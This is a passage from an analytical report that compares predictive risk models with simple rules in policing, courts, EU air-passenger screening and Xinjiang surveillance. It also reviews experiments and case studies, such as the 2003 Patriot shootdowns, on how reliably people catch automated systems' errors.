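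Recent arrests carry much of that information. On the shorter list of 500, a model that used only a person's own arrests identified 88 victims, compared with the full model's 83, a difference that could be due to chance. The arrests-only model still used machine learning on many detailed arrest counts. The researchers did not report results for the simplest rule, ranking people by their number of arrests in the past two years. That count was the input most strongly correlated with being shot, so the rule might have performed nearly as well.

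Even the full model's longer list missed 88% of the city's victims. A third of the victims had too little recent contact with the police to be in the data. Five in six of the 500 people ranked highest were not shot, which is why Heller and colleagues favour using the predictions to offer people help rather than to police them. In READI Chicago, a programme that did this, outreach workers proposed some participants and a related model identified others. Among the people the workers proposed, serious violence fell only for those the model also rated as high risk. The workers' judgement and the model's predictions seem to have contained different useful information, so testing either one alone would have missed the value of combining them.

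### COMPAS and the two-fact formula

American courts use another kind of risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, a commercial product. It draws on 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, and gives a score from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*.

Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a linear formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted rearrest nearly as well as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people recruited online to judge real defendants from short descriptions. These people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested would have been right 52% of the time, since 48% were arrested again within two years.

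Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, argued that this test was too easy for people. The participants saw only five relevant facts about each defendant and learned after each case whether they were right, which judges seldom do. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got much the same result. They then removed the feedback, added information and used groups in which fewer people reoffended.

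People did much worse under these conditions. When predicting arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%, participants without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. But predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have been right 89% of the time, so this result mainly shows that people overestimated the risk. In a more informative test, participants and formulas used fuller information to rank a group by risk, 9% of whom returned to prison. The half that participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% of them when ranked by an existing checklist, the LSI-R, and 80% when ranked by logistic regression.

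The reply therefore strengthens the case for formulas over unaided judgement, in line with older research on experts. It also shows that a formula can rank people better when it has more relevant information. It does not show a gain from complex machine learning, because the methods that beat people included a checklist and logistic regression, and it does not refute the finding that predictions from two facts nearly matched COMPAS. Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study contested the new results. Both studies tested members of the public, not judges, and both used official records of arrest or imprisonment, which also depend on what police and courts do.

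### Whether the results carry over to war

The algorithm improved most on a simple rule when choosing places, where it captured 1.6 to 1.9 times as many crimes as a method based on one week's crime count. Part of that gain may come from using a full year of data. Machine learning did 10% to 16% better than regression at identifying likely shooting victims. COMPAS predicted reoffending almost no better than a method that used only two facts about the defendant.

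Complex models would probably have less data to learn from in most wartime targeting. The Chicago researchers had records on hundreds of thousands of people and thousands of confirmed shootings. The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from, which strengthens the case for a simple rule there. The Chicago researchers could also check their predictions without harming anyone, while a strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether the prediction was right.

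Criminals and armed groups both adapt, but armed groups have more reason to and are better organised. The Los Angeles algorithm could rely on crime staying high on the same blocks for months. An armed group that noticed patrols returning to the same roads could move its attacks, and a courier who learned that frequent travel had exposed a colleague could travel less.

A targeting model might reach a higher precision than 16.6%, because good enough evidence could in principle establish whether someone belongs to an armed group now, while being shot next year depends partly on luck, including whether a bullet hits. An army would need confirmation of who belonged to the group, as reliable as Chicago's hospital reports, to know whether the model had reached that precision.

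Roadside bombs are probably the closest military equivalent to burglaries, because each explosion leaves a record of its time and place. An army could repeat the Los Angeles comparison on past data. It would select the same number of road stretches by three methods (a ranking by the previous year's attacks, a model and an analyst's judgment), then count how many of the next month's bombs were on the stretches selected by each method.

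## Rule-based screening of air passengers in Europe and residents of Xinjiang

European governments screen nearly everyone who flies into or out of the European Union, and the EU's highest court has barred them from using self-learning systems to decide which passengers fit a suspicious profile. In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, the police monitor the whole population with a system that also seems to consist in large part of written rules, though officials promote it as predictive big data.

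### Booking data, watch lists and patterns

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking, including the itinerary, payment, contact details, seat, baggage and fellow travellers. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a special unit in each member state. Germany's unit is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office. In *Ligue des droits humains* (CJEU, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the records, taken together, can reveal a person's travel habits, relationships and finances.

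The unit's computers compare each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and test it against "pre-determined criteria", which German officials call patterns. The patterns are meant to find offenders whom the police do not yet know. A hypothetical pattern for drug couriers might flag anyone who pays in cash less than two days before departure, flies a known smuggling route and returns within three days. Staff then review each hit and pass confirmed hits to the border police or customs.

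### Hits and confirmed hits in Germany

The German federal government (Bundesregierung) reports the numbers in its answers to parliament. The table combines figures from *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Frequent flyers are counted more than once.

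| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers screened | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Automatic cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Automatic cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases confirmed on review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Precision of the automatic checks | 42% | 41% |
| People border officers found and identified | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Of these, people wanted for arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |

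In 2025 the computers flagged about one passenger in 700, and reviewers rejected 59% of those cases. The unit has 100 posts, so its staff could spend nearly 40 minutes on each case if they did nothing else. By comparison, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.

The number of people whom officers found and identified equals only 5% of the automatic cases, but this figure understates the precision because about three-quarters of the confirmed hits concerned objects, probably mostly lost or stolen travel documents. The government has no figures on what came of those hits. Without the objects, about 24,200 confirmed cases remain, and officers found the right person in roughly half of them. Some of the other people had probably booked a flight but not taken it. These shares are approximate because one case can contain several hits and the government may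 have counted objects by hit rather than by case.

### Errors in names and errors in profiles

Database matches produced 98% of the automatic cases in 2025. When such a match is wrong, the cause is usually two people with similar names or a mistyped document number. A reviewer can often tell whether the match is right from a date of birth, and a border officer can tell from a passport. Targeting rarely has ground truth this good, but these checks confirm only the passenger's identity. If the database entry is itself out of date or unjustified, a correct match passes the error on, as happened with the old military label at Minab.

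A profiling error is harder to detect. A passenger may have paid in cash and flown a route used by smugglers, but be visiting a sick parent. A luggage search may settle a suspicion of drug smuggling, but it will not establish whether someone is planning an attack. A reviewer who confirms a pattern hit is judging only that the passenger seems worth a closer look.

The German federal government does not publish how many pattern cases reviewers confirmed, and the 2025 totals are consistent with any precision from 0% to 100% for the patterns. For database cases, the totals put the share confirmed between 39.5% and 41.4%. The lower figure assumes that reviewers confirmed every pattern case, and the higher figure assumes that they confirmed none.

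The patterns raise few false alarms. They flagged about one passenger in 38,000, so their combined false alarm rate was at most about 0.0026%, a third of the lowest rate the NSA reported for its courier model. They have to be this narrow because offenders are so rare among passengers. Nobody knows what share of the people they are meant to find they miss, but it may be nearly all of them.

The court cited a European Commission review which found that at least five in six people flagged across the EU in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, a precision of at most 17%. The German figure of 41% comes from later years and includes objects, so it does not necessarily show an improvement.

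According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the Commission defended the system by arguing that only a small fraction of passengers' data went to law enforcement, so the system identified high-risk travellers without troubling honest ones. The small fraction shows that the burden on travellers is limited, but it isn't evidence that the system picks the right ones, because a random draw of the same size would also involve only a small fraction of passengers.

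### Why the court excluded self-learning systems

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In June 2022 the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (EDRi, 2022), a network of digital rights groups called it regrettable that the directive had survived.

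The CJEU held that the directive excludes machine-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to them, without human intervention or review, because such criteria are not "pre-determined". It added that the opacity of these systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The reviewer would then have no reasons to check, and the passenger could not effectively argue in court that the result was discriminatory.

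The judgment also sets conditions for the criteria that people write. Even a neutrally worded criterion must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of their ethnic origin, religion or another protected characteristic. Criteria must take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones. In the invented courier pattern, an exonerating circumstance might be having flown the same route every month for years. Staff must regularly revise the criteria based on experience to reduce false positives.

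The court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" and accepted that it limited the system's suitability. But the automated checks had already identified some passengers who posed a risk, so the court did not consider the system unsuitable. It held that suitability "essentially depends" on human review, and that staff must not pass on a hit unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion.

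The evidence of success came from the same Commission document as the five-in-six figure. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, objected that the document's 13 case studies could not establish that the system was necessary, because the Commission had not shared their details. Even detailed cases would not have shown how many of the suspects ordinary police work would have caught anyway.

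### Whether a model could reduce the false alarms

Before the judgment, researchers and policy papers generally assumed that self-learning algorithms would probably produce the criteria (Thönnes, 2021). There is a reasonable case for using machine learning this way, because a model can weigh many weak signs together and every reviewed hit gives it another labelled example. German staff review thousands of pattern cases a year, which would provide far more examples than the seven known couriers the NSA had. Even a gain as modest as machine learning's over regression in Chicago would spare some innocent travellers a search.

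In Germany, however, profiling causes very few of the false alarms. Reviewers rejected about 146,600 cases in 2025, of which at most 4,615 came from profiling patterns. A perfect profiling model would therefore have prevented no more than about 3% of the false alarms, though it might also have found more offenders.

The other 97% came from matching against databases, where better data could help more than a better algorithm. Two adults with the same name rarely share a date of birth, so a rule requiring both to match would remove most coincidental matches. It would also miss wanted people whose date of birth is wrong in either file. A model could help match records despite spelling variants and typing errors. The court's ruling on self-learning systems may not prevent this, because the directive applies the word "pre-determined" to criteria and not to database matching.

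The EU has since chosen to improve the data. New regulations will require airlines to send identity data collected at boarding, partly to validate the booking records. According to the German government, the central router for these data was still under construction in June 2026.

It is less clear whether a unit may use a model that engineers have trained, tested and then frozen. The court's wording seems to allow this, since such a model does not change itself, but a reviewer would still find a random forest difficult to understand. The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as meant to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing criteria. It would be safer to use a model only to suggest conditions, which staff would then test and write down as a short rule.

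The German unit had 83 active patterns in October 2025, of which the border police had requested 53, customs 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office three. Half had been in use for six months or less and the oldest dated from December 2021, which is consistent with the duty to revise them. Pattern cases fell by a third between 2024 and 2025 although passenger numbers rose by 15%, which could mean fewer false alarms or more misses.

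Other parts of the judgment have changed how long Germany keeps the data more than how many people it screens. The court ruled out keeping every passenger's data for five years, and in 2025 Germany deleted 585.5 million records after six months and kept about 399,000 in depersonalised form. The court also ruled out blanket screening of flights within the EU unless a country faces a genuine terrorist threat. Germany selects these flights by a risk assessment, and at the end of 2025 it was processing all incoming routes from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones.

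### The police app in Xinjiang

Since late 2016 the Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang on a mass scale, many of them in "political education" camps. One of their main tools is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on everyone in the region and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined the mobile app officials use to access the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it.

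The app sends officials "investigative missions" when a person meets certain conditions. At petrol stations, for example, a camera reads the number plate and the driver swipes an identity card. If the driver is not the car's registered owner, the system tells an officer to find out why. For several conditions, the app gives the officer a menu of explanations.

| Condition | Some of the explanations on the menu |
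|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | New appliances, renovation, farming, no explanation |
| A car disappears from the tracking data | Under repair, lent, sold, outside Xinjiang |
| An identity card disappears from the tracking data | At school, in hospital, already in political education |

The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Other triggers include staying abroad "for too long", leaving one's registered area without permission and using someone else's phone. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. It also treats avoiding the front door and donating to a mosque as suspicious, although most of the conditions do not mention religion or ethnicity.

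Some conditions flag a person's relatives, which multiplies false alarms. The app prompts officers to investigate people related to someone who has a new phone number. If 1% of residents changed their number in a month and each had ten relatives, this condition alone could flag nearly 10% of the population.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system appears to work through "simple conditional statements", such as "if a, then b", and may be less sophisticated than the authorities have advertised. In March 2016, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military contractor that built the system, had announced a big data programme that would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism. Government procurement documents mention "predictive warnings" sent to checkpoints, and officials have described "sophisticated" systems that target terrorists "with precision".

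The app shows that simple rules were an important part of the system, but not whether they were all of it. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers did not log in or connect to the servers, calls the central system "largely a black box". A statistical model there could be deciding what counts as unusual electricity use, or ranking people before the missions reach an officer's phone. The researchers' copy of the app dated from November 2017, and the contractor opened a research laboratory with the Xinjiang police that year, so the methods may have changed since.

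### The list from Aksu

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a spreadsheet that an anonymous source had leaked to Radio Free Asia. It listed more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then sent to camps between 2016 and 2018. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and two experts on the region judged it authentic.

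Most people were on the list because of their relationships or communications, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone the authorities distrusted. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was listed as having "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being "generally untrustworthy". Some entries cited being born after the 1980s, which is about as weak a sign as being a "male between the ages of 20 and 40" was in the American drone campaign.

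Human Rights Watch says the "vast majority" of the people on the list were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour, but it gives no exact share. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10%, or just over 200 people, and did not allege that any of them had committed, plotted or supported violence. About four in five of these were relatives of someone suspected or detained. The rest, about 2% of the whole list, had themselves downloaded or shared forbidden "terrorist" or "extremist" material. The other 90% were not all detained for lawful acts, since some entries mention false documents or earlier convictions.

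The list includes only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others the platform flagged and officials cleared. It also does not show how the central system chose the names. The short reasons are consistent with written rules, but a clerk could have added them after a model picked the person.

An anonymous official who had worked with the platform said that the police at first detained anyone whom officials marked as suspicious after reviewing its results. Later each area had a quota for arrests, and the police began to detain people "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Officials also had too many alerts to check properly, so they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. If this single account is right, the number of detentions depended on the quota, not on the strength of the evidence.

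The Chinese government says that aggressive surveillance is necessary to counter separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang suffered serious violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Estimates of the number of people in the camps run up to one million. If the camps held one million people, and another 13,000 terrorists were among them, only 1.3% of the detainees would be terrorists, so even the government's own figure does not support the claim of precision.

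### Who can inspect the rules

Passengers in Europe cannot look up the patterns either, because publishing them would help smugglers avoid matching them. But the CJEU required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If a passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. Data protection officers also have access to them. A judge can read the rule about cash and smuggling routes, ask how many innocent people it has flagged, and order a remedy.

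People in Xinjiang have no formal way to find out what information the platform holds on them, and administrative officials decide whom to detain without involving a court. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places, but they did not say which condition he had met.

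A judge could read a rule about petrol stations as easily as a rule about plane tickets. Outsiders learned of the Xinjiang rules only because someone obtained the app and someone else leaked a spreadsheet. Until then, officials could describe simple conditions as advanced prediction with little risk of contradiction. The German system is more open, but outsiders still cannot judge how well its profiling works because the figures for patterns are missing. The German government could publish the number of confirmed pattern cases each year without revealing the patterns.

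## Experiments on how people use machine advice

In Germany, Israel and the United States, a person is supposed to review what the computer flags before anyone acts on it. The value of this safeguard depends on how often the reviewer catches the computer's mistakes. Targeting records almost never show how often that happens, but researchers have measured it in experiments where they knew the right answers.

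### Errors of commission, errors of omission and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a name that a program should not have listed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The Minab school strike may have involved an error of omission, if staff were relying on Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

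The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Teaching reviewers to distrust the computer is therefore not a safe remedy either.

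### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people would follow worthless advice. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

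| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The falls in accuracy apply only to the half of rounds in which the robot disagreed. If accuracy stayed the same in the other half, both groups would have done better without the robot. The students would have scored about 63% overall and the online group about 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

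The participants were not clearly being unreasonable. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they had no way to check its answers. In the online experiment they rated it as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, and an unsure person has good reason to follow a more capable partner. Their only clue to its reliability was how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time should disagree with a 90% accurate robot in about four rounds out of 12, and this robot disagreed in six. But a 90% accurate robot would also disagree six or more times in about one game out of five, so six disagreements were only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. The experiment mainly shows what people do when they can't tell how reliable an adviser is, as when an analyst never learns whether past targets were correct.

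Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, although its agreement carried no information. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the computer's verdict is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

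More reassuringly, participants were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the people in the picture as civilians, so they were more likely to resist advice to kill than advice to hold fire. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real military procedures, and they recruited university students and members of the public, not soldiers. They recommend repeating the work with military and police personnel.

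### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to a real military job. About 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right half the time, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

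People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it contradicted their first answer in about half of all rounds, so they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. They followed a well-tested human adviser most often, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the machine more often than the human.

Reliance on the machine rose and then fell with people's background in AI, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. However, the estimates differ by at most nine percentage points,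 and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The results for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence that knowledge helps. When they had to choose between their own answer and the algorithm's, those with little background in AI chose correctly about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot.

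Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from civilians. Kahn and colleagues later tested that assumption. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. (They also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which it was right.)

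Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs about as often for both.

The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right while the civilians got 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following the advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but other explanations are harder to rule out. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The study therefore cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference.

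The study provides little evidence about algorithm aversion. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. But the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so this would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. The study could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not correct their answers in rounds without advice.

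The cadets had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers, whose age and experience could make them more or less prone to both faults.

The two tasks also suggest that people resist bad advice better when they can check it. Most participants in the drone simulation followed the bad advice, but they had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, while the cadets had a guide in front of them. The studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the pattern would matter for targeting, because an analyst can recheck a vehicle that Maven has labelled far more easily than an officer could recheck a name from Lavender.

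### When a person and a machine do worse than one alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them unrelated to security. Each had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used a standardised difference:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the alternative) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

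People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Here g is the difference in standard deviations. If people with AI averaged 78 on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people alone would average about 72, and the better of the people or the AI alone would average about 80.

The result depended heavily on the conditions.

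| Experiments | People with AI compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One team ran the same experiment on several tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

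*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on newer systems, used AI agents to search for and read studies of generative AI. The agents found 420 papers, which overlapped little with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, it is not obvious that better models have closed the gap between people with AI and the better of the two alone.

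For targeting, these results suggest that human review helps more with image recognition than with risk scores. Analysts outperformed Maven in the Army's 2024 tests, as people outperformed the AI in the bird task. Selecting suspected militants from phone records may be more like the hotel-review task, where people do little better than chance. If so, an officer who overrules the program by intuition would on average make the list of suspects worse, but could still improve it with evidence the program lacks, such as a recent picture of the house.

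Results varied widely around these averages, and hardly any of the tasks involved danger or an enemy trying to deceive. No army has published scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together for any one of its systems, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

### The Patriot missile in 2003

The best-documented military case of automation bias involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that used no machine learning. Its software classifies objects on radar by fixed criteria such as flight path. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

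The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Army trained Patriot crews to respond fast, fire early and rely on the system's judgement. With a short delay, the software would probably have changed its classification of the Tornado, because the aircraft was altering its course.

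Trust in the software was only one of the causes. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that the Army should have based them on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado even if the battery's crew trusted the software.

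After this, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any missile was fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had led the Army's study of how its crews used Patriot. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or had forgotten it.

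American units fired on 11 targets in the war, nine of which were real missiles, for a precision of 82%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is a false alarm rate of about 0.005%, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery. Because real targets were so rare, even this low rate meant that nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft.

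In the official findings, the institution was more at fault than the operators. The board found that the system was largely automatic and its operators had been trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

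Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, cites the Army's inquiry, which criticised training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this, so crews who had never seen the software fail had little reason to question it.

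### What an independent reviewer is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a reviewer's independence can matter. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer examines the evidence without seeing the program's output and catches 70 of the errors, leaving 30. Another sees the output first and catches only 15, leaving 85. The independent reviewer also rejects 90 of the 900 correct nominations, while the other rejects 18.

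| | No review | Sees the verdict first | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 85 | 30 |
| Correct targets rejected | 0 | 18 | 90 |
| Total approved | 1,000 | 967 | 840 |
| Precision | 90% | 91% | 96% |

An army could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target, whether the reviewer judged each case independently or saw the machine's verdict first. But a reviewer who sees the verdict first raises precision by only about one percentage point. A second reviewer of the same kind would help little. If each caught 15% of the errors that reached them, 72 out of 100 errors would still get through. Two independent reviewers who each caught 70% would leave nine, provided they did not tend to miss the same cases.

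An army can't tell from the approval rate alone which kind of reviewer it has, because a reviewer who approves 97% of nominations could be careless or could be checking a very good list. A better test would mix 50 nominations that staff know to be wrong into the reviewer's ordinary work. The independent reviewer should catch about 35 of them, and the other reviewer should catch seven or eight. This test requires only 50 known errors, so an army could run it even if it never learns the truth about most of its targets.

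Reviewers with little time are less able to judge a target independently. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong and that the errors reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Reviewers can also fail to judge independently when no machine is involved. For example, analysts in Kabul interpreted eight hours of video in light of one tip.

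### Remedies and how well they worked

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is not enough to stop them from deferring to it. Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, and many then abandoned it. If the independent reviewer in the example above saw the program's verdict afterwards and gave way in 58% of disagreements, as the students did, the number of errors caught would fall from 70 to about 29. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much deciding first helps. To keep the benefit of an independent first answer, an office could lock that answer and send every disagreement to a third person, which in the example would mean 160 cases out of 1,000.

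There is weaker evidence that extra time helps. In the drone simulation, participants had unlimited time to study the final picture, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time is unclear. Waiting helps most when new evidence is coming. The Patriot crew would probably have seen the Tornado's classification change if it had waited, but an officer who spends ten minutes instead of one on the same outdated file may learn nothing more.

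Displaying the machine's uncertainty to people has had disappointing results. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing people how confident the AI was nor explaining its recommendation significantly affected performance. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its recommendations were explained, but this finding came from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. General warnings also seem to have little effect. Most people followed the robot despite its statement that it could be wrong. Telling the public that an adviser was still in testing lowered their reliance on it by less than two percentage points, though the cadets responded much more strongly to the same information.

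Some designs force people to think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it or request it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such designs reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. They propose testing the same designs on life-or-death decisions.

The cadets' results and the Patriot inquiries give some support for training, although neither isolates its effect. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army had not made the training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Practice on cases where the software is wrong may be especially important when the software is usually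 right. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check the machine's complete answer. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone (0.22), but this could have been chance. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed more studies and found that teams that divided the work did significantly better than teams that did not, though this too was a comparison between different experiments. In a targeting office, software could search the databases for conflicting records and old images, while the analyst judged from the latest picture who was in the building, without seeing a score.

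## Whether the AI label speeds decisions or justifies them

Armies have adopted AI for targeting without publishing evidence that it picks the right targets more reliably than a good checklist. Two claims about its main effect are common. The speed claim is that AI lets armies make more decisions in less time. The legitimation claim is that it makes decisions look objective, lawful or nobody's fault, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

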